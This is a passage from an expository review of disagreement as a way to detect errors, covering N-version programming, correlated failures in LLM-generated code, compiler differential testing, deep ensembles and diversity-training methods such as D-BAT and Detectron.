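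Testing may also change which errors remain. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests are good at catching one programmer's slips, but that misconceptions that programmers share are more likely to survive. Bishop describes an experiment with three reactor programs in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Specification faults are often shared because all the programmers read the same document. So although a well-tested program may have few errors left, comparing it with other programs will be worse at finding them.

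### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and three former students criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics objected mainly that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual class project and that N-version programming, done properly, was much more rigorous. The specification was only six pages long, and a program could be as short as 327 lines. The critics also considered 200 test cases far too few. Researchers at UCLA had run their own experiment, with a 64-page specification and paid teams of two, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

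Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had never tested whether its programs failed independently. The group had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail together. They argued that the long specification was no advantage, because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results and so left the programmers less room to differ. In response to the criticism that the programmers were inexperienced, they noted that one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. They also cited a later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. That team, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

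The critics, then, had no data contradicting the experiment's result on whether failures are independent. Their belief that a stricter process reduces shared faults has more support. Bishop counts eight similar faults in the Knight-Leveson programs, the most widespread of which affected four of the 27. A later flight-control experiment with a stricter process had two such faults, and neither affected more than two of 12 programs. Bishop also suspects that the launch task was close to a worst case, because its results depend on many "or" conditions, as the reactor-protection programs' alarms do.

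Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as a failure whenever most of the programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has failed, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep the system running. But Joseph's point is a good one if the aim is to raise an alarm, because programs that fail in different ways still disagree.

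### The same task, forty years later

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise programs, have made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models in total. Each model made one attempt at the program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case entry test, and most of the rejected attempts had not produced a usable program.

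Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, about 3.7 times the 115 or so expected if failures were independent. The ratio in 1986 was about ten. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, raised the number of coincidences expected by chance, so the lower ratio does not show that the agents' failures were closer to independent. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs, while the numbers expected by chance were 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

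Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 can contain them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the larger circle returns the wrong answer.

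The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several makers, though the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures of any kind. There were 146 pairs in which the two programs were in different languages and each failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Some Gemini programs also repeated a problem from 1986 in a new form, comparing angles in a way that was correct in exact arithmetic but gave different answers at limited precision.

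Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and found that majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of this improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173.

Their figures also show how much the circle mistake limited the vote. They are consistent with a group of 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. At least two of these programs would appear in 5,406 of the trios. If the vote failed on all 419 inputs in each of those trios, the average over all trios would be 130.96 failures, close to the reported 130.99. In 4,590 of the 5,406 trios, only two programs would belong to the group, so the third would disagree and the comparison would flag the error. In the other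 816, about 5% of all trios, all three programs would fail together.

Ron and colleagues tested only one task and ran each combination of agent, model and language once. They name shared training data as a possible reason for the overlap. Still, more than a third of the accepted programs appear to have shared one error, even though the agents were about as different as a developer could make them by choosing different makers and languages.

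### Mixing models, languages and prompts

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared these choices directly on many more tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each remaining pair of programs with failures, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if failures had fallen on tests at random.

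On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. This rose to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The calculation treats every test in a set as equally hard, so some of the overlap comes from certain tests being harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. But comparing the programs doesn't reveal a shared failure, whatever its cause.

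Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much a majority vote improved reliability, as a share of the improvement it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. These are the results for groups of three.

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and helped for all twelve. Changing the language helped less. Varying the prompt made little difference, even though one of the three prompts was a request for unconventional solutions. Adding more programs didn't help much either, as groups of five also achieved 0.44 overall. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for five.

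Some combinations of models were much better than others. The two with the least overlap, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 in groups of three. But no mixture was more reliable than the best model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 when paired with the next best partner. A developer who wants the most reliable answer should therefore test the best single model before using a vote. The study measured only error correction, so it doesn't rule out using a weaker model to check the best one. It also left out the largest frontier models, so its results may not apply to them.

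Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 of the partly correct programs by hand. In one problem, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same basic mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the arrangement. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. The phrase accurately describes the programs' reasoning but is too pessimistic about error detection, because programs that make the same mistake in different ways will disagree on some inputs, and those disagreements can help a developer find the mistake.

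### Why comparison works so well for compilers

Comparison before release has been most successful in testing compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. This method is called differential testing. In *Csmith testing*, Cuoq (2012) attributes its standard description to McKeeman in 1998 and explains that it works well if the tester can generate programs that should give the same results when compiled with either of two compilers.

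*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs for testing compilers. Several compilers translate the same program. The tester runs each translation, which prints a number summarizing its final state, and compares the numbers. With three or more compilers, the one that disagrees with the majority is usually at fault.

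The difficult part is avoiding false alarms. The C standard lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning, such as when a calculation exceeds the largest number a signed integer can hold, and another 52 in which compilers may choose between several behaviors. Two correct compilers can disagree in any of these cases, so Csmith checks each piece of code as it writes it and discards pieces that could make the result ambiguous. Any disagreement is then almost certainly a real error.

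Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and mistranslated another without warning. One version of the widely used compiler GCC translated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. The compilers' own test suites had missed these errors because a fixed set of tests contains few of the odd combinations of features that a random generator produces.

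Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They contrast this with the Knight-Leveson result and suggest that the compilers' different internal formats explain it. Most of the bugs were in the middle stages of the compiler, which work on an internal version of the program, and each compiler has its own format for that version. The launch programs all had to solve the same geometric problems, so their programmers could misunderstand the same geometry, whereas the problems that a compiler's middle stages solve depend partly on its own design. The compilers' developers had built them separately for reasons other than testing, and the differences happened to be in the part where most of the bugs were.

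It also helped that random programs take almost no effort to generate and that a false alarm wastes only a tester's time. Developers could fix the common bugs, which would otherwise have hidden rarer ones, and then run the comparison again. Yang and colleagues did most of their testing on GCC and LLVM, another open-source compiler, because the teams behind them responded quickly to bug reports.

The absence of shared errors is only partly reassuring. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed an error shared by every compiler. Their evidence against errors shared by only some of the compilers is good, because they could have noticed such errors and they checked by hand the programs that exposed a failure. But they designed Csmith to concentrate on the compilers' middle stages, and they say it is poor at finding departures from the C standard. Shared errors seem most likely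 among those departures, because all the compilers' developers have to interpret the same document.

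## Ordinary ensembles as a gauge of accuracy without labels

Neural networks trained on the same examples can share errors, just as programmers working from the same specification can. Most machine learning ensembles still consist of such networks, because the easiest way to get a second network is to repeat the training. The members differ only in their random starting points, the order of the training examples, or sometimes their architecture. Developers use disagreement between them to flag individual inputs as doubtful and to estimate a network's error rate on a whole dataset. Enforced disagreement is worth the extra effort only if it does these tasks better than ordinary ensembles do.

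### Marking unfamiliar inputs

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard recipe for a deep ensemble and recommends training five networks on the full dataset. For a new input, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities for each class. If one network assigns 95% probability to a digit being a 3 and another assigns 95% to it being an 8, their average is split almost evenly, which marks the digit as doubtful even though each network gave a high probability to its own answer.

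Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. No answer could be right, so a good ensemble should have been unsure. As they added networks, the averaged predictions became much less certain on letters but stayed confident on digits. They saw a similar pattern when they trained on images of digits and tested on photos of objects, and when they trained on dogs and tested on everything else in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. Giving each network a different random sample of the training data, a mild way of forcing disagreement, made the ensemble worse.

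### Estimating an error rate from two training runs

Disagreement can also be used to estimate an error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture twice on the same labeled images, changing only the initial weights or the order of the examples. They then ran both networks on new, unlabeled images and measured how often their predictions differed. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate, although it could have been anywhere from zero, if the networks made identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image. The table gives their averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes.

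| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting point | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 |
| Starting point only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 |

The estimate is most accurate when the networks train on separate images, but that takes twice as many labels. Networks that train on the same images disagree a little too rarely, so the estimate is too optimistic. Jiang and colleagues found roughly the same match between disagreement and error on two other image collections. The match also held, more loosely, when they cut the training set to 2,000 images and the error rate rose to 50% or more.

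A pair of networks can be a good gauge of the error rate and still miss many of the errors. Suppose two networks answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 1,000. If they also disagree on 1,000, then each must be wrong alone on 500, and both must be wrong together on the other 500. The disagreement rate gives exactly the right error rate, but comparing the networks exposes only half of each one's errors, and half of the flags are false alarms for whichever network is in use. (Coverage can be higher with more than two possible answers.)

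### The condition behind the estimate

Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated as a group, meaning that the share of networks giving an answer matches how often that answer is right. For example, on brain scans where 80% of the networks that a training procedure might produce would report a bleed, two networks picked at random disagree 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of every 100 such scans show a bleed. A randomly picked network then misses 20% of those 80 bleeds, or 16, and wrongly reports a bleed on 80% of the other 20 scans, which is another 16, so its error rate is also 32%. The two rates are equal at every other level of agreement by the same calculation, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

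If only half of these scans showed a bleed, the networks would still disagree on 32% of them, but a randomly picked network would be wrong on 50%. Calibration requires that when all the networks agree on an answer, it is always right. The condition therefore rules out errors that the whole ensemble shares, which are the ones that comparing networks can't detect.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. A developer must label some of the new data to check whether an ensemble is calibrated on it, and could then use those labels to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the note. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption on data similar to the training data, where an estimate is least urgently needed.

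Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration holds up. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on a set that adds images of the same classes from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on the set with the added images. However, the gap between error and disagreement leveled off even as calibration got worse, so the estimate was more reliable than the theory behind it could explain.

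Jiang and colleagues' own tests on shifted data gave mixed results. They used photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training networks on one style and testing them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photos. Without labels, a developer could not have told these three cases from the rest.

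*Bound to Disagree* (2026) avoids the calibration condition by comparing a network with a second model whose error rate has a proven upper limit. If the second model is wrong on at most 5% of inputs and the two disagree on 3%, the network can't be wrong on more than 8%, because whenever it is wrong, either the two models disagree or the second model is wrong too. (The full result adds a margin for sample size.) This gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, but the proven limit applies only to data from the same source. For shifted data, researchers have derived limits by training another network to disagree with the first as much as possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that if this training finds too little disagreement, the true error can exceed the limit.

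### Following accuracy when the data change

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, developed a method for shifted data that doesn't assume calibration. It builds on other researchers' finding that networks' accuracies on new data often fall on a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the original data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks often falls on a line too, and that the two lines nearly coincide. The agreement line requires no labels from the new data, so a developer can use it in place of the accuracy line.

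The developer collects several networks, measures each one's accuracy on labeled data of the original kind, and measures how often each pair agrees on the original data and on the new data. The developer then rescales these rates with the probit function, which stretches both ends of the percentage range, fits a line through the pairs' agreement rates, and uses it to estimate each network's accuracy on the new data. For photos with artificial fog, the line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear photos has a probit value of 1.645, so its estimated value on foggy photos is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, or about 88% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies, which a developer wouldn't have, gives about 87%.

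A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. The table compares this version with treating the agreement rate as the accuracy, showing how far each method's estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points.

| New data | Line method | Agreement rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Photos with artificial fog | 1.45 | 3.47 |
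| A newly collected version of ImageNet | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| Wildlife camera images | 4.95 | 7.35 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 5.47 | 6.79 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. A developer could have seen this from the agreement rates and distrusted the estimate, which is an advantage over the simpler method. Most of the tests used at least 150 networks, but snapshots saved during a single training run also worked, with average errors of 2.19 and 3.61 points on two datasets. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks.

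Baek and colleagues don't know why the two lines coincide, and they found that the lines don't coincide for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The method therefore depends on a regularity that has held on many benchmarks but that nobody can confirm for a new dataset without labels.

### When every network learns the same false cue

Suppose that in a set of training photos, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can classify all of them correctly using only the background, and retraining it from a new starting point is likely to produce another network that does the same. If several such networks are tested on 1,000 new photos, 400 of which show a cow on a beach or a camel in a meadow, they all get those 400 wrong. Their accuracy is 60%, but they never disagree, so the method with two training runs would estimate an error rate of zero. The line method would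 also miss the errors, because the networks agree perfectly on both the old and new photos, just as they would if accuracy had not dropped.

The experiment with letters contains a small real example. The networks agreed most on "I", because it looks like a 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, also warns about members with highly correlated solutions.

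A false cue doesn't always make networks agree, though. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes ensembles of three networks trained on digits whose color indicated the answer. When color predicted the digit perfectly in training, accuracy on digits without the cue was 41%, compared with 95% when the cue was weaker. In the tests of uncertainty, the networks trained with the perfect cue gave confident but conflicting answers on virtually all samples. They probably disagreed, unlike the networks in the cow example, because the cue was missing rather than misleading. A beach leads every network to answer "camel", whereas a digit without its color gives the networks no shared cue, so each falls back on something arbitrary. Ordinary ensembles may therefore reveal reliance on a false cue when the cue is absent but miss it when the cue is misleading.

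Ordinary ensembles are also better suited to detecting errors that come from overfitting, where a network has learned accidental details of its training examples. *United We Stand* (2023) found that networks agree less on these wrong predictions than on correct ones. Such errors depend partly on the training run, so another run has a fair chance of avoiding them.

### What an ensemble adds to one larger network

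Even when disagreement rises on unfamiliar data, it may add little to what a single network's confidence already shows. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) split an ensemble's uncertainty into the disagreement between members and the average uncertainty of the individual members. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, but it was nearly the same when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally unsure. So the networks disagreed more on shifted images mostly because each was already less sure. This suggests that an ordinary ensemble is a less independent check than it seems. However, the study compared familiar and unfamiliar images, not right and wrong answers, so it leaves open whether disagreement can pick out some confident errors.

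Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that performed equally well. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on shifted data. So high disagreement on an image mostly indicated that a bigger network would do better on it. Ensembles were no more robust to shifted data than single networks with the same accuracy on the original data, even when the members had different architectures.

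Later theory supports this. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied simplified networks with more parameters than they need to fit their training data. They proved that a very large ensemble of these networks makes the same predictions as a single, extremely wide one, and that disagreement between members measures the expected effect of adding capacity. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when each member is itself an ensemble, disagreement between members shrinks toward zero as the members grow, and its title extends the idea to large models. If a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, retrained copies of it will disagree less as the network grows, but any error that all the smaller networks share will remain.

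### Rewarding disagreement in large networks

If large networks differ too little, one possible remedy is to reward them for differing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four training terms that do this, similar to negative correlation learning. They trained 574 ensembles, weighting the terms to encourage disagreement in some and discourage it in others.

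Encouraging disagreement, as the older advice recommended, improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of three-network ensembles fell from 71.49% with ordinary training to 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one. Discouraging disagreement did little harm to large networks, and 74% of 149 ensembles did as well as with ordinary training or better. The pattern was the same on a shifted version of CIFAR-10.

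Abe and colleagues argue that the harm arises because most of a large network's predictions are already confident and correct. If three networks each give the right class a probability of 98%, they can differ noticeably only if at least one lowers that probability. If one drops to 50%, the average falls to 82%, and the other two can't make up the loss because a probability can't exceed 100%. When networks predict unbounded numbers, a prediction that is too high can cancel out one that is too low, and large networks of this type did benefit from the reward.

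These results concern the accuracy of the averaged prediction, so they are more about correcting errors than flagging them. Abe and colleagues also found that most of the images on which the rewarded networks strongly disagreed were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. They point out that a reward that produced disagreement only on errors would amount to a perfect error detector. If disagreement were used as an alarm, much of what the reward adds would be false alarms.

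Using different architectures doesn't directly reduce accuracy, because each network can still be trained for accuracy alone. In more than 1,000 ensembles, Abe and colleagues found that mixed architectures were slightly better than copies of one architecture with similar accuracy. Choosing more accurate networks helped far more, although the best networks made nearly identical predictions.

In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) formed all 364 possible trios from 14 varied networks. Trios whose members disagreed more tended to improve less on their best member, and most majority votes were less accurate than that member alone. This is probably partly because weak members disagree more. A later version of the study, *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, reports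 that mixing architectures produced more varied predictions than negative correlation learning did, but typically didn't make ensembles more resilient to damaged images.

These experiments show that rewarding disagreement on the training examples, where large networks are already mostly right, is a poor way to make an ensemble more accurate. None of them directly measured how many shared errors the added differences exposed. Abe and colleagues found that earlier studies had reported significant accuracy gains only for small networks or when researchers brought in other training data.

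## Networks trained to disagree on new data

Rewarding networks for disagreeing does less damage if the reward applies only to new, unlabeled inputs. Each training example has a known right answer, so a network that differs from the others there usually has to be wrong. On new inputs, the training data may leave several answers open. One group of methods therefore trains two or more networks to give the right answers on the labeled training data and different answers on a batch of new data. The networks then disagree mainly on the new inputs whose answers the training data don't settle.

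In the cow and camel example, the first network goes by the background, so it is wrong on the 400 of the 1,000 new photos that show the animal on the other background. A second network trained in the ordinary way would probably make the same errors. But suppose the developer rewards the second network for disagreeing with the first on the new photos. It can't reverse the background rule, because it would then get the training photos wrong. If it goes by the animal's shape, it gets every training photo right and disagrees with the first network on exactly those 400 photos. The disagreements then reveal all of the first network's errors before anyone has labeled a new photo. They don't show which network is right, but a person could settle that by looking at a few of the disputed photos.

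### Finding a second cue

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version of this recipe D-BAT. They train the first network normally. The second network then minimizes

loss on the training data + α × agreement with the first network on the new data,

where α is a weight that the developer chooses. With two classes, the agreement penalty for each new photo is

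−log(p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) × p₂(cow)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network gives a cow on a beach a 95% probability of being a camel. If the second network does the same, the chance of different answers is 9.5% and the penalty is 2.35. If the second network gives 95% to "cow", the chance is 90.5% and the penalty drops to 0.10.

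Lee, Yao and Finn developed a similar method, DivDis, at about the same time. It penalizes mutual information, which measures how well one network's answers on the new data predict the other's. A network that always gave the opposite answer to the first would be perfectly predictable from it, so DivDis would penalize it as heavily as an exact copy. In the animal example, with equal numbers of cows and camels on each background, the shape network would share only about 0.03 bits of information with the background network, out of a possible 1. DivDis would therefore put little pressure on it to change, whereas D-BAT would keep pushing it to disagree on the other 600 photos too. After training with DivDis, the developer uses a few labels from the new data to choose between the networks.

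Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on six image collections, using the unlabeled test images as the new data. They reported the accuracy of whichever network did better on validation data. If the first network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, these figures set a minimum on coverage. For example, if the first network is right on 80.3% of all images and the second on 93.1%, the second must correctly classify at least 65% of the images the first gets wrong, which is 12.8% of all images.

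| Test images | Ordinary network | Best D-BAT network | First network's errors exposed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits whose color no longer matches | 12.3% | 90.2% | 89% |
| Clothing paired with a misleading digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89% |
| Vehicles paired with a misleading digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 47% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 65% |
| Birds on varied backgrounds | 86.0% | 88.7% | 19% |
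| Everyday objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 1% |

In the first three tests, an easy cue predicted the label perfectly in training but was useless afterward, so ordinary networks did little better than chance, while D-BAT produced a network that used the harder cue. The bird photos are closest to the animal example, but a minority of the training birds were on the "wrong" background, so ordinary networks could already reduce their training error by using the bird itself. The result on tissue slides is the most encouraging because nobody built a false cue into them.

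The extra disagreement reduced accuracy on familiar images only slightly. In a separate test with four networks and five classes of photo, a D-BAT ensemble was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary ensemble. On unfamiliar photos, the ordinary ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 90%, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 70%. Abe and colleagues had found that rewarding disagreement on the training examples made most ensembles of large networks worse, so it seems to matter a great deal which examples the reward applies to.

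D-BAT's success also depends on what the new data contain. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two equally good cues, that D-BAT's second network will use the cue that the first one ignored. The proof requires new examples in which the cues point to different answers. If every new cow were still on grass, the shape network and the background network would agree, and the penalty would not push the second network to learn shapes. When the researchers used different images for the penalty and the final test, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% on the vehicles and from 93.1% to 88.8% on the tissue slides.

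New data can also differ from the training data in an irrelevant but easily detected way. If the new photos came from a camera with a slightly blue tint, the second network could follow the background on normal photos and reverse its answer on bluish ones. That would satisfy both parts of the objective without the network learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails in this way when telling old data from new is easier than learning a second cue. A later method, scalable ensemble diversification, needs no separate new data because it trains networks to disagree on the hardest training examples. But if every cow in training is on grass, even the hardest examples can't separate the animal from its background.

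### Spotting a new disease

Sometimes the new data contain something for which the network has no correct answer. *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang) describes a hospital that checks each week's X-rays for diseases missing from the training data. A batch can mix known and new diseases, and nobody knows which scans, if any, show a new one.

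Their method uses ordinary training on deliberately wrong labels:

1. Take a network that has already learned from the labeled scans.
2. Give every scan in the new batch the same arbitrary label, such as "healthy", and train the network further on these scans together with the correctly labeled ones.
3. Stop before its accuracy on a separate set of labeled scans starts to fall.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the network and a different label, such as "unhealthy", and flag the scans on which the copies disagree most.

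This works because the network learns some of the arbitrary labels sooner than others. If a scan resembles many training scans, their correct labels make the arbitrary one harder to learn. A scan of a new disease resembles fewer training scans, so each copy of the network soon learns whatever label it was given. Stopping training before the copies learn the other arbitrary labels keeps the disagreement to the unfamiliar scans. A network that is too flexible, or that trains for too long, learns the arbitrary label for every scan in the batch, and the comparison then flags them all.

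Țifrea and colleagues also changed how disagreement is scored. An ordinary ensemble averages its networks' predictions, so two networks that both give "healthy" a probability of 50% have the same average as two that give it 95% and 5%. The new score measures the distance between each pair of networks' predictions before averaging. That distance is 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so the score can distinguish inputs on which every network is uncertain from inputs on which the networks make confident but conflicting predictions.

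The method did well on four difficult image tests, in which the new classes resembled the old ones. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the new-class images, it correctly left an average of 64% of the familiar images unflagged, compared with 38% for ordinary ensembles. To check how much of this advantage came just from seeing the new batch, the researchers also tested a simple classifier that learned to tell the batch from the training set without using disagreement. It averaged about 41%, so most of the improvement on these tests came from making the networks disagree.

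The results on medical images were uneven. The measure is the chance that a scan of a new disease scores higher than a familiar scan, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method raised the best earlier result from 0.55 to 0.77 on side-view chest X-rays and from 0.70 to 0.91 on retinal images. On front-view chest X-rays, it reached 0.46 and the best earlier method reached 0.52, so neither was useful. The medical collections had only two labels, healthy and unhealthy, which limited the ensemble to two networks. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that separate labels for the known diseases would improve the results.

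### Detecting a shift from ten samples

D-BAT and the disease detector look for particular inputs that a network may have wrong. A developer may first want to know whether the new data as a whole have moved outside what the network can handle. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) built a test for this, Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They measured how often it raised an alarm after only 10, 20 or 50 new samples, which is one measure of how early it detects a shift.

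Detectron trains a second network, which I will call a critic after later work, to match the training labels and to contradict the deployed network on the new samples. The critic minimizes

loss on the training data + λ × disagreement loss on the new samples.

The disagreement loss for each sample is the average of −log(probability) over every class except the deployed network's answer, so it is lowest when the critic splits its probability evenly among the other classes. With two classes, this is the same as training the critic on the opposite of the deployed network's answer.

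The weight λ is 1/(n + 1) for a batch of n samples. With 20 new photos, each disagreement counts for 1/21, so all 20 together count for less than one training photo. The critic therefore learns the training data first and disagrees only where this barely worsens its fit to that data. Detectron then trains another critic on the samples that the first one did not contradict, and repeats this for up to five critics in total. The result is the share of samples that at least one critic contradicted.

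That share means little by itself, because a flexible critic can disagree with the deployed network even on familiar data. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on 100 batches of familiar data that the deployed network hasn't seen, each the same size as the new batch. It flags the new batch if the disagreement there is higher than on 95 of those 100. Suppose that in 95 of the familiar batches, critics disagree with the background network on at most 3 of 20 photos. A new batch of 20 would contain about 8 animals on the wrong background, and a critic that used shape would disagree on all 8, so Detectron would flag the batch.

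This comparison also lets Detectron train on every new sample instead of holding half of them back for the test. Measuring the critics' disagreement on the same photos they trained on exaggerates it, but the disagreement on the familiar batches is exaggerated in the same way.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, tissue slides from another hospital, and heart patients from hospitals outside the training data. The table gives the percentage of 100 shifted batches on which each method raised an alarm, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. The entropy versions measure how evenly the networks' averaged probabilities are spread across the classes, instead of counting disagreements. The last column gives the best result from five other detectors, and the best detector was not always the same one.

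| New data | Samples | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Ordinary ensemble, entropy | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photos | 10 | 37 | 35 | 23 | 33 | 24 |
| | 20 | 54 | 56 | 40 | 52 | 10 |
| | 50 | 83 | 92 | 74 | 68 | 12 |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 97 | 97 | 10 | 14 | 42 |
| | 20 | 100 | 100 | 11 | 26 | 62 |
| | 50 | 96 | 100 | 13 | 82 | 89 |
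| Heart patients | 10 | 24 | 45 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| | 20 | 57 | 88 | 0 | 32 | 51 |
| | 50 | 82 | 100 | 32 | 64 | 98 |

The tissue slides are the clearest evidence so far that enforced disagreement can find a problem sooner. Detectron caught the change 97% of the time from ten slides, while an ordinary ensemble, using the better of its two scores, caught it 82% of the time from fifty. On the new photos, Detectron had a negligible advantage over that score at 10 and 20 samples. The heart comparison is less direct because Detectron used decision trees and the ordinary ensemble used small neural networks, although their accuracy was similar. One competing method beat Detectron's disagreement version on 50 heart patients.

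On the photos, the samples that Detectron's critics contradicted first also tended to be ones the deployed network had got wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues found that the network became more accurate on the remaining samples as each new critic removed those it could contradict.

### When a harmless change raises the alarm

All three of those shifts had made the deployed models less accurate, so the tests couldn't show how Detectron behaves when a change does no harm. The animal example suggests that it may not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose the deployed network goes by shape and labels all 1,000 new photos correctly. A critic can go by the background, get every training photo right, and disagree with the deployed network on the same 400 photos as before. The amount of disagreement is the same whether the deployed network has made 400 errors or none.

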